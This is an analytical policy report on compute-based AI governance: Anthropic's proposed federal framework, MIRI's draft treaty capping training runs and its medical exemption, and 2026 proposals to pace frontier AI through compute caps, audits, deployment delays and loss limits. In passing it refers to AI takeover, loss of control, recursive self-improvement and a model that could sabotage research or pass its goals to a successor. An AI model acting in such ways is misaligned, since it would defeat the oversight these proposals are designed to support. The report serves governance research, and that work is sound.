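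### The federal proposal and its 10^25 threshold

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for binding rules aimed mainly at the federal government. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that transparency was no longer enough and proposed regulating advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical testing.

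The framework would cover a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The scope provisions contain no exemption for research, universities, open-source models or military work. Universities would probably stay outside anyway, because few if any earn or spend that much on AI. Developers' half-yearly risk reports would have to cover internally deployed models that are substantially riskier than those they offer customers. Unlike the European exemption, which loosens the rules for research, the framework names research and development automated by AI as one of four risks that developers must assess.

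A developer could not avoid these duties by calling a model scientific, but it might try to avoid them through its accounting. A company whose AI makes its advertising more profitable could record the income as advertising revenue and deny that it comes from AI. The spending test makes this harder because the company would also have to keep its declared AI research spending below $1 billion, which investors might find unattractive.

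On 16 October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and critics attacked the bill from two sides. A company spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the threshold was too low. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he argued that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, and that large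 companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But under the June framework, that start-up would have no duties until its AI revenue or research spending also passed the second threshold. If the bill keeps that test, his objection is much weaker for small companies, though it still applies to fast-growing ones whose models are well behind the best. Anthropic had defended exempting smaller developers when it endorsed SB 53, arguing that they were less likely to build powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

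The framework ties the compute threshold to the amount of training that potentially dangerous models require, and says this amount may fall over time, which is also a reason to set the threshold below the frontier. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), California's legislature similarly found in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A threshold that always rose with the largest models would gradually exempt models once considered dangerous enough to regulate. The framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense.

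AI safety advocates thought the bill too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The bill would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim nevertheless praises its provisions on security and its ways of handling automated AI research and models that escape containment.

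If Congress passed such a bill, New York's university exemption would presumably disappear along with the rest of the state's frontier rules. Universities would then depend on the revenue and spending tests to stay exempt. Those tests would guard against relabelling more reliably than a test of academic purpose, but they would also leave a dangerous model unregulated if a small company trained it.

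Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic would revise the bill. The company's head of federal affairs conceded that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Amodei published five principles for AI legislation on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have a better chance after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may still resist it.

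## The 2025 draft treaty to ban large training runs, and the exemptions it allows

In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would ban large training runs. MIRI expects that using present methods to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress in general AI, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing models. The team concedes that the political will for this does not exist today.

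The draft is a cap, as the test-ban treaties were, and it contains an exemption for uses such as medicine.

### Three compute limits

The main rules depend on the total number of operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule | Models of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No report or approval | Hobby projects |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring | AlphaFold, xTrimoPGLM-100B |
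| Above 10^24 | Banned unless exempt | ESM3, Evo 2, DeepSeek-R1 |

A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training, including any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Developers have already released many large models for anyone to download. Governments can't stop people from using these models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

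The ban would start at 10^24 operations, well below the compute used to train the leading models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that threshold, and in a companion post MIRI put the cost of a run of that size at around a million dollars. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers learn this only after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would require, so MIRI chose a low threshold and expects negotiators to revise it.

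One reader of the post pointed out that the limit is far below the EU's and California's thresholds, which could make it look extreme to policymakers. Another objected that 10^20 operations might be enough for superintelligence. A single Nvidia H100 chip could do that many in little more than a day, so no government could enforce a limit at that level.

### What Article IV exempts

Paragraph 4 of Article IV lets the agreement's technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving cars, safety evaluations and anything else that its head, the Director-General, considers safe. An exemption can allow a run above 10^24 operations under the body's oversight, or give runs between 10^22 and 10^24 a presumption of approval. The United States and China, the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, can each veto an exemption.

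The paragraph sets no upper limit on the size of an exempt run and does not specify whether an exemption covers one run or a whole field. If the technical body examined every large run separately, this would be an authorised exemption in the full sense. If it exempted medical technology in general, developers would again have a reason to present other models as medical, though inspectors would still have to approve each run.

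MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member Executive Council to grant an exemption. In the November version, an exemption takes effect unless the United States or China objects. This makes approval easier by default, but other countries can no longer outvote either of them. The November version is stricter about monitored runs. Inspectors from both countries must approve them in writing, whereas the earlier version let a developer go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days.

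### The precedent of 1974

The commentary on Article IV cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for a numerical cap. It does not mention that the treaty exempted civilian explosions, and Scher and colleagues' report never mentions the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, which closed that gap. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 also lists the 1974 treaty among its precedents but not the 1976 one.

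Scher and colleagues quote the preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises all parties the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology, including by-products of work on nuclear explosives. They say the preamble of their draft treaty tries to follow this example.

The omission is striking because the article that cites the 1974 treaty also creates an exempt category. But the draft controls that category much more tightly, since a developer needs permission from a body whose decisions its government's main rival can veto, whereas in 1974 each government could decide for itself that an explosion was peaceful. Discussing the history of 1976 would mainly have highlighted that the draft sets no ceiling on exempt runs.

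### A medical model of 5 × 10^24 operations

Suppose an American company wants to train a model that reads scans and patient records and answers doctors' questions in plain language. The run takes 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit. The model has 100 billion parameters and trains on about 8.3 trillion tokens, of which 60 percent are scans, test results and other clinical data and the rest are text. Training would take about two months on 1,000 H100s.

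Under Article II, a run that exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Other governments would therefore not have to prove what the company intended before imposing sanctions or, as a last resort, taking necessary and proportionate cyber or military action. The presumption removes the kind of defence that India offered in 1974, when it called its nuclear explosion peaceful. It covers only unauthorised runs, however, so a company that wants to mislabel a model would do so in its application for authorisation.

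The Director-General must judge whether the activity is safe, and a medical purpose is not enough to show that it is. A model that could carry out AI research would be just as dangerous if a hospital had ordered it. The Director-General would also have to predict what the model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues decided to limit compute because nobody can make such predictions with confidence, yet their exemption depends on one. The prediction is easier for a model trained only on scans than for one also trained on more than 3 trillion tokens of text.

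Read literally, the reporting rules cover every run above 10^22 operations, including exempt ones. The developer must report all its training code and data and estimate the total compute. With this information, inspectors would easily catch a general-purpose model that its developer had labelled medical after adding a few medical papers to the training data.

This company's application is harder to assess. Its text accounts for 2 × 10^24 operations, which is already twice the limit. The company can truthfully argue that doctors want to ask questions in ordinary language and that varied text helps the model answer them. Inspectors can measure how much of the text is general, but they have no obvious way to decide how much general text a medical model needs. They also can't tell from the data whether the company plans to sell the same model to law firms.

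An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run at the training site, and either can demand changes. They might tell the company to leave the text out of the training data. Doctors could then put questions to an existing language model, which the draft allows people to keep using, and that model could use the new one to read scans. This arrangement might be less convenient, but a model trained on clinical data alone would be much easier to exempt with confidence.

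A Chinese inspector would have little reason to overlook a disguised American project, and this rivalry is probably the best protection in the procedure. But it also means that officials from a rival country would see honest applicants' patient records and trade secrets. The draft requires logs of who looks at the data and forbids inspectors to take any of it away. Some companies would still rather not apply, just as American officials in 1959 did not want to open their civilian nuclear devices to Soviet inspection.

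Inspectors would also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. MIRI explains that the list would allow methods that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones, because their use would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. The list doesn't help inspectors check a model's purpose, since developers can use much the same methods to train a model on scans, proteins or conversation. A general-purpose model built with old methods would therefore pass. A purely medical model that needed a new method would fail until the technical body added that method to the list.

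During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. It can also rerun some of the declared computation to check that the company is doing what it said. A company that switched its training data from scans to computer code halfway through would run a serious risk of being caught.

**Tests of the finished model.** Under Article XIII, the technical body can test whether the model is good at things that a scan reader doesn't need, such as writing software. These tests measure ability, so they don't depend on knowing the developer's purpose. But they come after training, and the article uses the results to decide whether to change the thresholds. Neither Article XIII nor Article IV sets out what to do if an exempt model turns out to be more general than expected. Ordering the company to delete the model might not help.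 *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later paper by one of the draft's four authors, calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, since models are easy to copy and developers routinely make many copies during training.

The company could also train the model further afterwards. Article IV leaves runs below 10^22 operations free of oversight, which is enough to train a model of this size on about 17 billion more tokens. This would take roughly a week on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities. If the medical model had already learned a lot from general text, the extra training might bring out abilities that the inspectors had not seen. The technical body could reduce the risk by exempting the run only if the model stays in a monitored facility and the company asks before training it further.

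### Telling a narrow model from a general one

Paragraph 4 does not use the word "narrow", but later descriptions of the exemption do. MIRI's summary mentions specialised runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes", and Barnett would permit runs in "narrow, safe domains" if monitors can verify that only approved work is running. Article VIII, which restricts research, comes closer than paragraph 4 to defining the term, by permitting work on specific applications that does not advance general cognitive capabilities. None of these texts gives a test for deciding which models are narrow.

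The EU's rule of thumb, based mainly on whether a model can generate language, would be a reasonable starting point for deciding which models are general-purpose. Under it, a model that only labels scans would not be general-purpose, but one that converses with doctors probably would be. The rule would also work for a driving model that turns camera images into steering commands, but less well if the developer built it on top of a language model.

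Even a clear test of whether a model is narrow would not show that it is safe. A DNA model might help someone design a pathogen without bringing superintelligence any closer. The Director-General could refuse to exempt it, since "safe" is a broad word. But Scher and colleagues were concerned with superintelligence, and they offer no criteria for judging the risk from pathogens.

Safety evaluations do not fit well in a list of narrow uses. Evaluators who want to study the dangers of a powerful general-purpose model need such a model, so an exempt run above 10^24 could produce what the treaty bans. Most evaluators test existing models, and they might only want to exceed the 10^23 limit on further training, to see how much more dangerous an old model could become. Paragraph 4 does not mention that limit, but its wording is probably broad enough to cover it.

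Some critics of the draft would go further and let safety researchers work with more capable models, which could serve both as subjects for experiments and as research assistants. Defenders reply that a safety team could ask the technical body for more compute, and independent researchers could confirm that the experiment needed it. That confirmation would not show whether the resulting model was safe to create.

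### What the treaty would forbid without the exemption

Without paragraph 4, the cap would stop developers from training more protein models as large as ESM3, DNA models as large as Evo 2, or larger successors to either. Neither model looks like a step towards superintelligence. The treaty is meant to last for decades, so this work would stop for a long time. Scher and colleagues want to preserve the benefits of specialised AI, and they would find it harder to win support for a treaty that also banned medical models.

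But the more attractive the exemption, the more pressure the technical body will face to grant it. In a later post, MIRI proposes attracting hesitant countries by giving them access to the coalition's computers for socially beneficial uses. A country that joined for that reason would resent it if the body rejected its first hospital project. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and to promise benefits that have yet to appear. He also says the public might oppose a halt partly because it hopes for medical breakthroughs. Those hopes would make refusing a medical application especially unpopular.

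The veto offers some protection against this pressure, but it would work badly if the two powers traded favours. The United States might accept a doubtful Chinese driving model in return for China's approval of a doubtful American medical one. Either government could also block a harmless project to hold back the other's industry. Requiring every party's consent, as the CTBT does for civilian explosions, would make such bargains harder. But it would be far too slow for medical models, which are in more demand than civilian explosions, so the draft has to allow a greater risk of wrong approvals.

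An exemption can also become riskier over time. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year at those rates, a run of 5 × 10^24 operations could achieve what previously took between 1.5 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. The draft's research bans and its list of techniques would slow this progress if they worked. Otherwise, the technical body would have to review old exemptions as well as the general threshold.

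The exemption seems worth keeping, because removing it would forbid useful models for little gain in safety, but it would be safer with a ceiling. A ceiling of 10^25 operations for exempt runs would allow a model trained with five times the compute of Evo 2, and would limit the damage if the Director-General misjudged an application. Developers would still have an incentive to relabel runs as exempt, because exempt runs would have a separate threshold. The 1976 limit on peaceful nuclear explosions removed that incentive by matching the limit on weapons tests.

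MIRI has not published much more about the exemption. When it released the draft, it promised to look at how signatories might circumvent the treaty. The posts it had listed by September 2026 include ones on secret projects, distributed training and algorithmic progress, but none mentions exemptions in its title.

### Higher caps and safety cases

A higher general cap would reduce the need for an exemption. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. One of the four is the MIRI draft, and another is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes its cap as a "Compute Pause Button". The medical model would fare very differently under them:

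| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Medical model of 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Needs an exemption |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | No figure given | Below the ban |
| Miotti | 10^27 | 10^25 | Below both limits |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Below both limits |

Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals also regulate computing speed. Under Miotti's, licensing or monitoring starts at 10^17 operations a second, and the company's 1,000 chips can together perform about 10^18. The company would still face some supervision, but it would not have to show that its model was medical. A cap of 10^27 is also well above what the largest known biological models use, so their developers would not need a special category.

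The drawback of a 10^27 cap is that it would also apply to general-purpose models. It would permit runs a thousand times as large as MIRI's limit, which makes sense only if such runs are still safe. Negotiators who consider 10^24 the highest safe level for general-purpose models can't accommodate medical models by raising the cap for everybody. They have to choose between allowing an exemption and banning some harmless work.

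An exemption could depend on evidence of safety instead of the field of use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limits on run size as an imprecise way to reduce risk and suggests that large runs may eventually be safe if the developer presents a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system will not cause serious harm. Under such a rule, the medical company would gain nothing from the medical label. It would have to supply evidence about its model's abilities and safeguards, as would a maker of general-purpose models applying for the same exemption. But a convincing safety case before training would currently require predictions about new models that MIRI thinks nobody can reliably make.

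## Proposals of 2026 to cap compute for capabilities research but not for safety or customers

Several proposals of 2026 would limit how a company divides its computing power rather than the size of each training run. They would cap compute for capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, but not for safety research or serving customers. Whether the cap applies to a project therefore depends on how the project is labeled.

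The proposals came out of a campaign to "pace the frontier". In late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, define pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of ability appear. In September six AI and chip companies agreed to a White House accord on monitoring their models, but it set aside no compute for safety research, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written two essays in favour of pacing. One of his principles, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier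 Essay* (2026), is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

### Dean and Larsen's cap on capabilities research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a detailed proposal in November. Companies would first account for all their compute and then shift some of it away from capabilities research. The accounting has four steps:

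1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), along with who ran it and on which chips. For research jobs the log includes the code and datasets. For customer queries it records whether the company later trains on them.
2. The company converts different chips into a common unit, then sorts the workloads into capabilities and non-capabilities, partly with AI and partly by hand. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
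3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of non-capabilities projects, for example 30, drawn in proportion to the compute they used.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with these shares:

| Use of compute | Before, percent | After, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
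| Customer use that feeds into training | 2 | 1 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Capabilities research and development | 64 | 19 |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The capabilities total includes customer use that feeds into training, so it falls from 66 to 20 percent. Customers receive about two-thirds of the freed compute.

A cap could be stricter than in this example. The blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do most of the research) by a year. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy.

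A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting the capabilities share from 66 to 15 percent divides it by 4.4. Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Gan. If a company's total compute grew that fast, capabilities research would have as much compute about 13 months after the cut as it had before. After that it would have more, because a percentage cap allows more research as the company grows. Serving more customers would also bring in money for more chips.

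### Anthropic's published shares

Anthropic has started to release figures that could go into such a disclosure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures.

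Gan reports that Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. This is close to the share in Dean and Larsen's first column, where 4 of the 68 points for research go to work outside capabilities. Anthropic's estimate depends on best-effort labels, so it could be much too high or much too low.

Gan also draws on Anthropic's registration statement to financial regulators. Paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73 percent or more in 2026 covered free users and internal use as well as research, so it does not measure the share spent on capabilities research. The filing describes Anthropic's compute as one pool that the company plans as a whole rather than by workload. Anthropic would probably need much more detailed records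 before an auditor could check a 15 percent cap.

### How accurate an audit would have to be

Dean and Larsen think their basic accounting method is too weak to verify a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to distort the figures. They claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. They list the misclassification of capabilities work among the proposal's main weaknesses.

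How much an error of 6 percent matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capabilities, the most the cap allows, could be using 21 percent, or two-fifths more. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan's model assumes, the company's research would go about 18 percent faster than intended. The cap would still have a large effect, because under the same assumption research at an uncapped 66 percent would go more than twice as fast as at 15 percent.

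The random sample in the disclosure could reveal large mistakes. If a tenth of the compute logged as non-capabilities research belonged in the capabilities total, a sample of 30 projects drawn in proportion to compute would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2 percent were misclassified, the chance would be about 45 percent. Readers would also have to recognise the mistake from a short description, which might be hard for anyone outside the field.

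Auditors may see convincing evidence that they cannot publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. An audit of compute shares would face the same conflict, because descriptions of research projects are often trade secrets. Competitors who are supposed to slow down together would have to trust the auditor without seeing all the evidence.

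### What counts as a capabilities activity

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if the work improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The agreed statement of 1976 similarly excluded development tests, even of civilian nuclear explosives. Typical capabilities work includes running experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, and training more capable models. It also includes running existing models inside the company to help with any of this.

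This definition leaves many doubtful cases. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to make it precise enough for a law or a voluntary commitment. They want a cap on the category to slow AI progress substantially, and to keep doing so if companies adjust or reframe their work. They also want reasonable experts to agree in most cases on whether an activity falls in the category, even if those experts disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

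Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exclude some work, including narrow safety activities, narrow product development and the use of models by people outside the company. These exclusions let companies spend the rest of their compute on safety. They also spread power, and knowledge of what the models can do, beyond the companies.

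The proposals err toward counting unclear cases as capabilities research, even if that includes some harmless work. They also treat activities that need very little compute as too small to affect the total. This is sensible, although a small experiment can occasionally produce a valuable idea. Developers would usually still need a lot of compute to find out whether the idea works in a large model, and that compute would count.

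Three hypothetical projects show how the definition might work:

- **Detecting lies.** Researchers study the internal activity of an existing model and build a detector for statements the model represents as false. They use it only to monitor the model. This looks like a narrow safety activity, so it would probably stay outside the cap. If the company later used the detector to train a more reliable model, that training would be much harder to exempt.
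- **Admitting uncertainty.** A team trains a model to say when it doesn't know an answer. People who rely on the model are safer, but the model is also a better product and a better research assistant. Dean and Larsen's definition puts the project in the capabilities total because it has both effects. The preference for false positives leads to the same answer.
- **Handling insurance claims.** A company adapts a model to one insurer's forms and procedures. If the model learns only where to find a policy number and which form to send, this is narrow product development. If the training also makes the model better at operating unfamiliar software in general, it could help with AI research too. Experts would need test results to classify the project, and might still disagree about how much general improvement is acceptable.

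The second project also shows a drawback of a strict definition. A company under a 15 percent cap would have to choose between training its model to admit uncertainty and running an experiment expected to improve the model's abilities much more. Companies could end up doing less safety work that has commercial benefits, even though they have often been willing to pay for it.

Westover and Sheffield suggest that if the definition proves hard to apply, regulators could drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. Auditors would no longer have to decide whether the lie detector is a narrow safety project or whether the insurance model has learned anything general. But all safety research would have to compete with capabilities research for compute under the cap, unless regulators also set a minimum for safety. This competition would remove much of the reason for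 capping only capabilities research instead of all research.

### Can safety work be separated from capabilities work?

Some methods that came out of safety research have made AI products much better. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used human ratings to train language models to follow instructions, a technique that safety researchers had helped develop. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A cap that exempted all work with a safety purpose would have exempted this training.

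Safety tests can also be hard to separate from tests of ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of language models' scores on safety tests with their general capability, as measured by standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models did better on several of the safety tests, including ones about ethics and truthfulness. A company could therefore report progress in safety when it had only built a more capable model. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, however, more capable models looked more dangerous.

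The models and many of the tests behind these correlations are now obsolete. The correlations also come from comparing finished models, so they don't establish how much a safety project contributes to capabilities. Scores on a truthfulness test may rise with general ability even if truthfulness researchers have done nothing to improve that ability.

Other safety work makes models less capable. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them safer but worse at reasoning. Auditors could easily separate a project like that from capabilities research, at least if later training does not restore the lost ability. Overall, the evidence suggests that auditors could separate some kinds of safety work fairly well, especially monitoring and refusal training, but would struggle with work on honesty, reliability and following instructions. None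 of these studies measures how much a company's whole safety programme speeds up its capabilities research, which a regulator would most like to know before setting a cap.

Lifland and colleagues proposed a rule that would spare auditors from deciding whether research was really about safety. Companies would devote minimum shares of their compute to serving outside users (for example, 70 percent) and to "transparent" safety research (for example, 25 percent). Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the transparent share, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to put its most valuable capabilities research in that share, because competitors could read it.

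If a published safety project improves capabilities, every developer gets the improvement, which is also a drawback of publication in China's draft export rules. Some research on dangerous abilities should probably stay secret, and whoever grants exceptions for it would again have to judge individual projects. The example minimums would leave only 5 percent of compute for everything else, making them much stricter than Dean and Larsen's 15 percent cap.

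### Gan's model of an early commitment to safety

A regulator might have to set compute shares before anyone knows which kinds of safety research work. Gan, an economist, modelled this decision for a single AI company that divides all its compute among capability research, safety research and customers.

In the model, capability research advances in proportion to the square root of its compute, and speeds up as the AI models doing the research improve. Safety research builds up knowledge S, which multiplies the risk at each later moment by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves the remaining risk. In the baseline, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns in other ways, such as by studying the AI models it already runs. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only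 about a fifth.

Gan starts with a company that uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. In this scenario, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI better than the top human experts, and the chance that humans lose control is 75 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, and stresses that the results follow from that scenario and do not estimate the real risk.

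If customers are allowed to lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during those 18 months, moving compute from them to safety raises the safety share to 14.8 percent and cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 58 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers that chance to about 51 percent with the same loss to customers. The best schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later. Halving the capability share would delay the endpoint by only 4.1 months, since research speed falls less than compute does and the company's compute keeps growing.

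Gan then supposes that the regulator must commit to fixed shares without knowing how safety research works. The model includes 13 possibilities, such as safety research being less productive or its lessons not carrying over to stronger models. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the fixed rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice a fully informed regulator could make among the same options, so waiting for better information would gain very little.

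But when safety compute also advances capabilities, the regulator's lack of information can make the outcome up to 5.9 percentage points worse. Under a given rule, this spillover makes models improve sooner and reduces customers' losses. The outcome is worse because a regulator who had known about the spillover would have used those gains to support more safety research.

The model supports setting aside safety compute early, but it doesn't show that a company would keep to the allocation. Gan assumes that a regulator can observe how a company uses compute and enforce the allocation, so no one in the model mislabels compute. The spillover problem occurs even when all compute is labeled correctly. Committing early has a small downside only compared with the other available choices. In one scenario, where the danger continues after AI surpasses human experts, the chosen rule still leaves a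 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan's results also bear on whether customers should gain compute, as they do in Dean and Larsen's table. When capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, it is better in Gan's model to take the compute for extra safety work from that research, because each percentage point removed causes little delay. Anthropic's 73 percent for early 2026 would support doing this if nearly all of it went to capability research, but the answer also depends on how much customers value additional compute.

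### Delays on using new models for research

A company could also slow down by keeping its newest models out of AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, so a model finished in January 2027 could start helping with research in October. A model able to sabotage the research or pass its own goals to a successor would also get the opportunity later.

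*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes such a delay from a freeze, which bars companies from using models above a fixed level of ability for AI research. According to the post, compute caps are about as good as delays and freezes, or slightly better, and it recommends combining them if politically possible. A cap would slow research immediately, while a delay or freeze would do more in the long run. The post responds to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who prefers blocking internal use of new models to reallocating compute.

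A delay avoids purpose labels only if it covers enough uses. If it applies just to AI research, auditors still have to decide whether an employee who asks the newest model to fix some code is doing research or working on a product. A rule against all internal use would require auditors only to distinguish staff from customers. A rule that also covered customers would need no such distinction, but everyone, including safety researchers, would have to wait for the new model.

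Inspectors would also have to account for the company's chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any form of pacing fails if a company can ignore it on unmonitored computers. He therefore wants companies to start verified disclosures even if they have not agreed on a limit. A rule against using a new model internally may require a less detailed classification of research than a 15 percent cap, but it requires much of the same inventory of chips and workloads.

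### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of limit, based on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. The loss is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Researchers often report the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. At one in six, the loss would be about 1.79 and the perplexity 6.

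*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal for developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in response.

This limit applies regardless of purpose, like the shared yield limit of 1976. Unlike a limit on training compute, it also accounts for better algorithms, because a developer that reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute would still have reached the limit. A DNA model such as Evo 2 would presumably predict ordinary text very badly, so a limit based on text would not cover it, even without a biological exemption. Such a limit would also not address the biological risks of these models.

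The main difficulty is that loss measures only the first stage of training, called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks, to improve skills such as mathematics and coding. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

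Kaplan wrote on 4 December that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system of pacing would need to address them. Lorica reports an objection from Anthropic that a limit on loss would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Another objection from Anthropic is that companies could spend the waiting period finding better ways to train models, then make a large jump once the limit was lifted.

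The second objection is close to what Lifland calls a software overhang. If companies delay training but keep improving their methods, unused improvements pile up, and a rival might steal them in the meantime. A cap on capabilities compute reduces this problem because it covers reinforcement learning and experiments on algorithms as well as the final training run. A loss limit is easier to apply to one model, but it doesn't cover much of the work that makes the next model better.

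Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think it would be good but worse than other forms of pacing, partly because companies could game it. They also list four problems that Pachocki had raised:

- It is difficult to compare the loss of models from different companies. They may divide text into different tokens, for example, which changes the average.
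- A loss figure says little about which dangerous tasks a model can do.
- The measure misses progress outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low the loss can go, since some of what people write is unpredictable.

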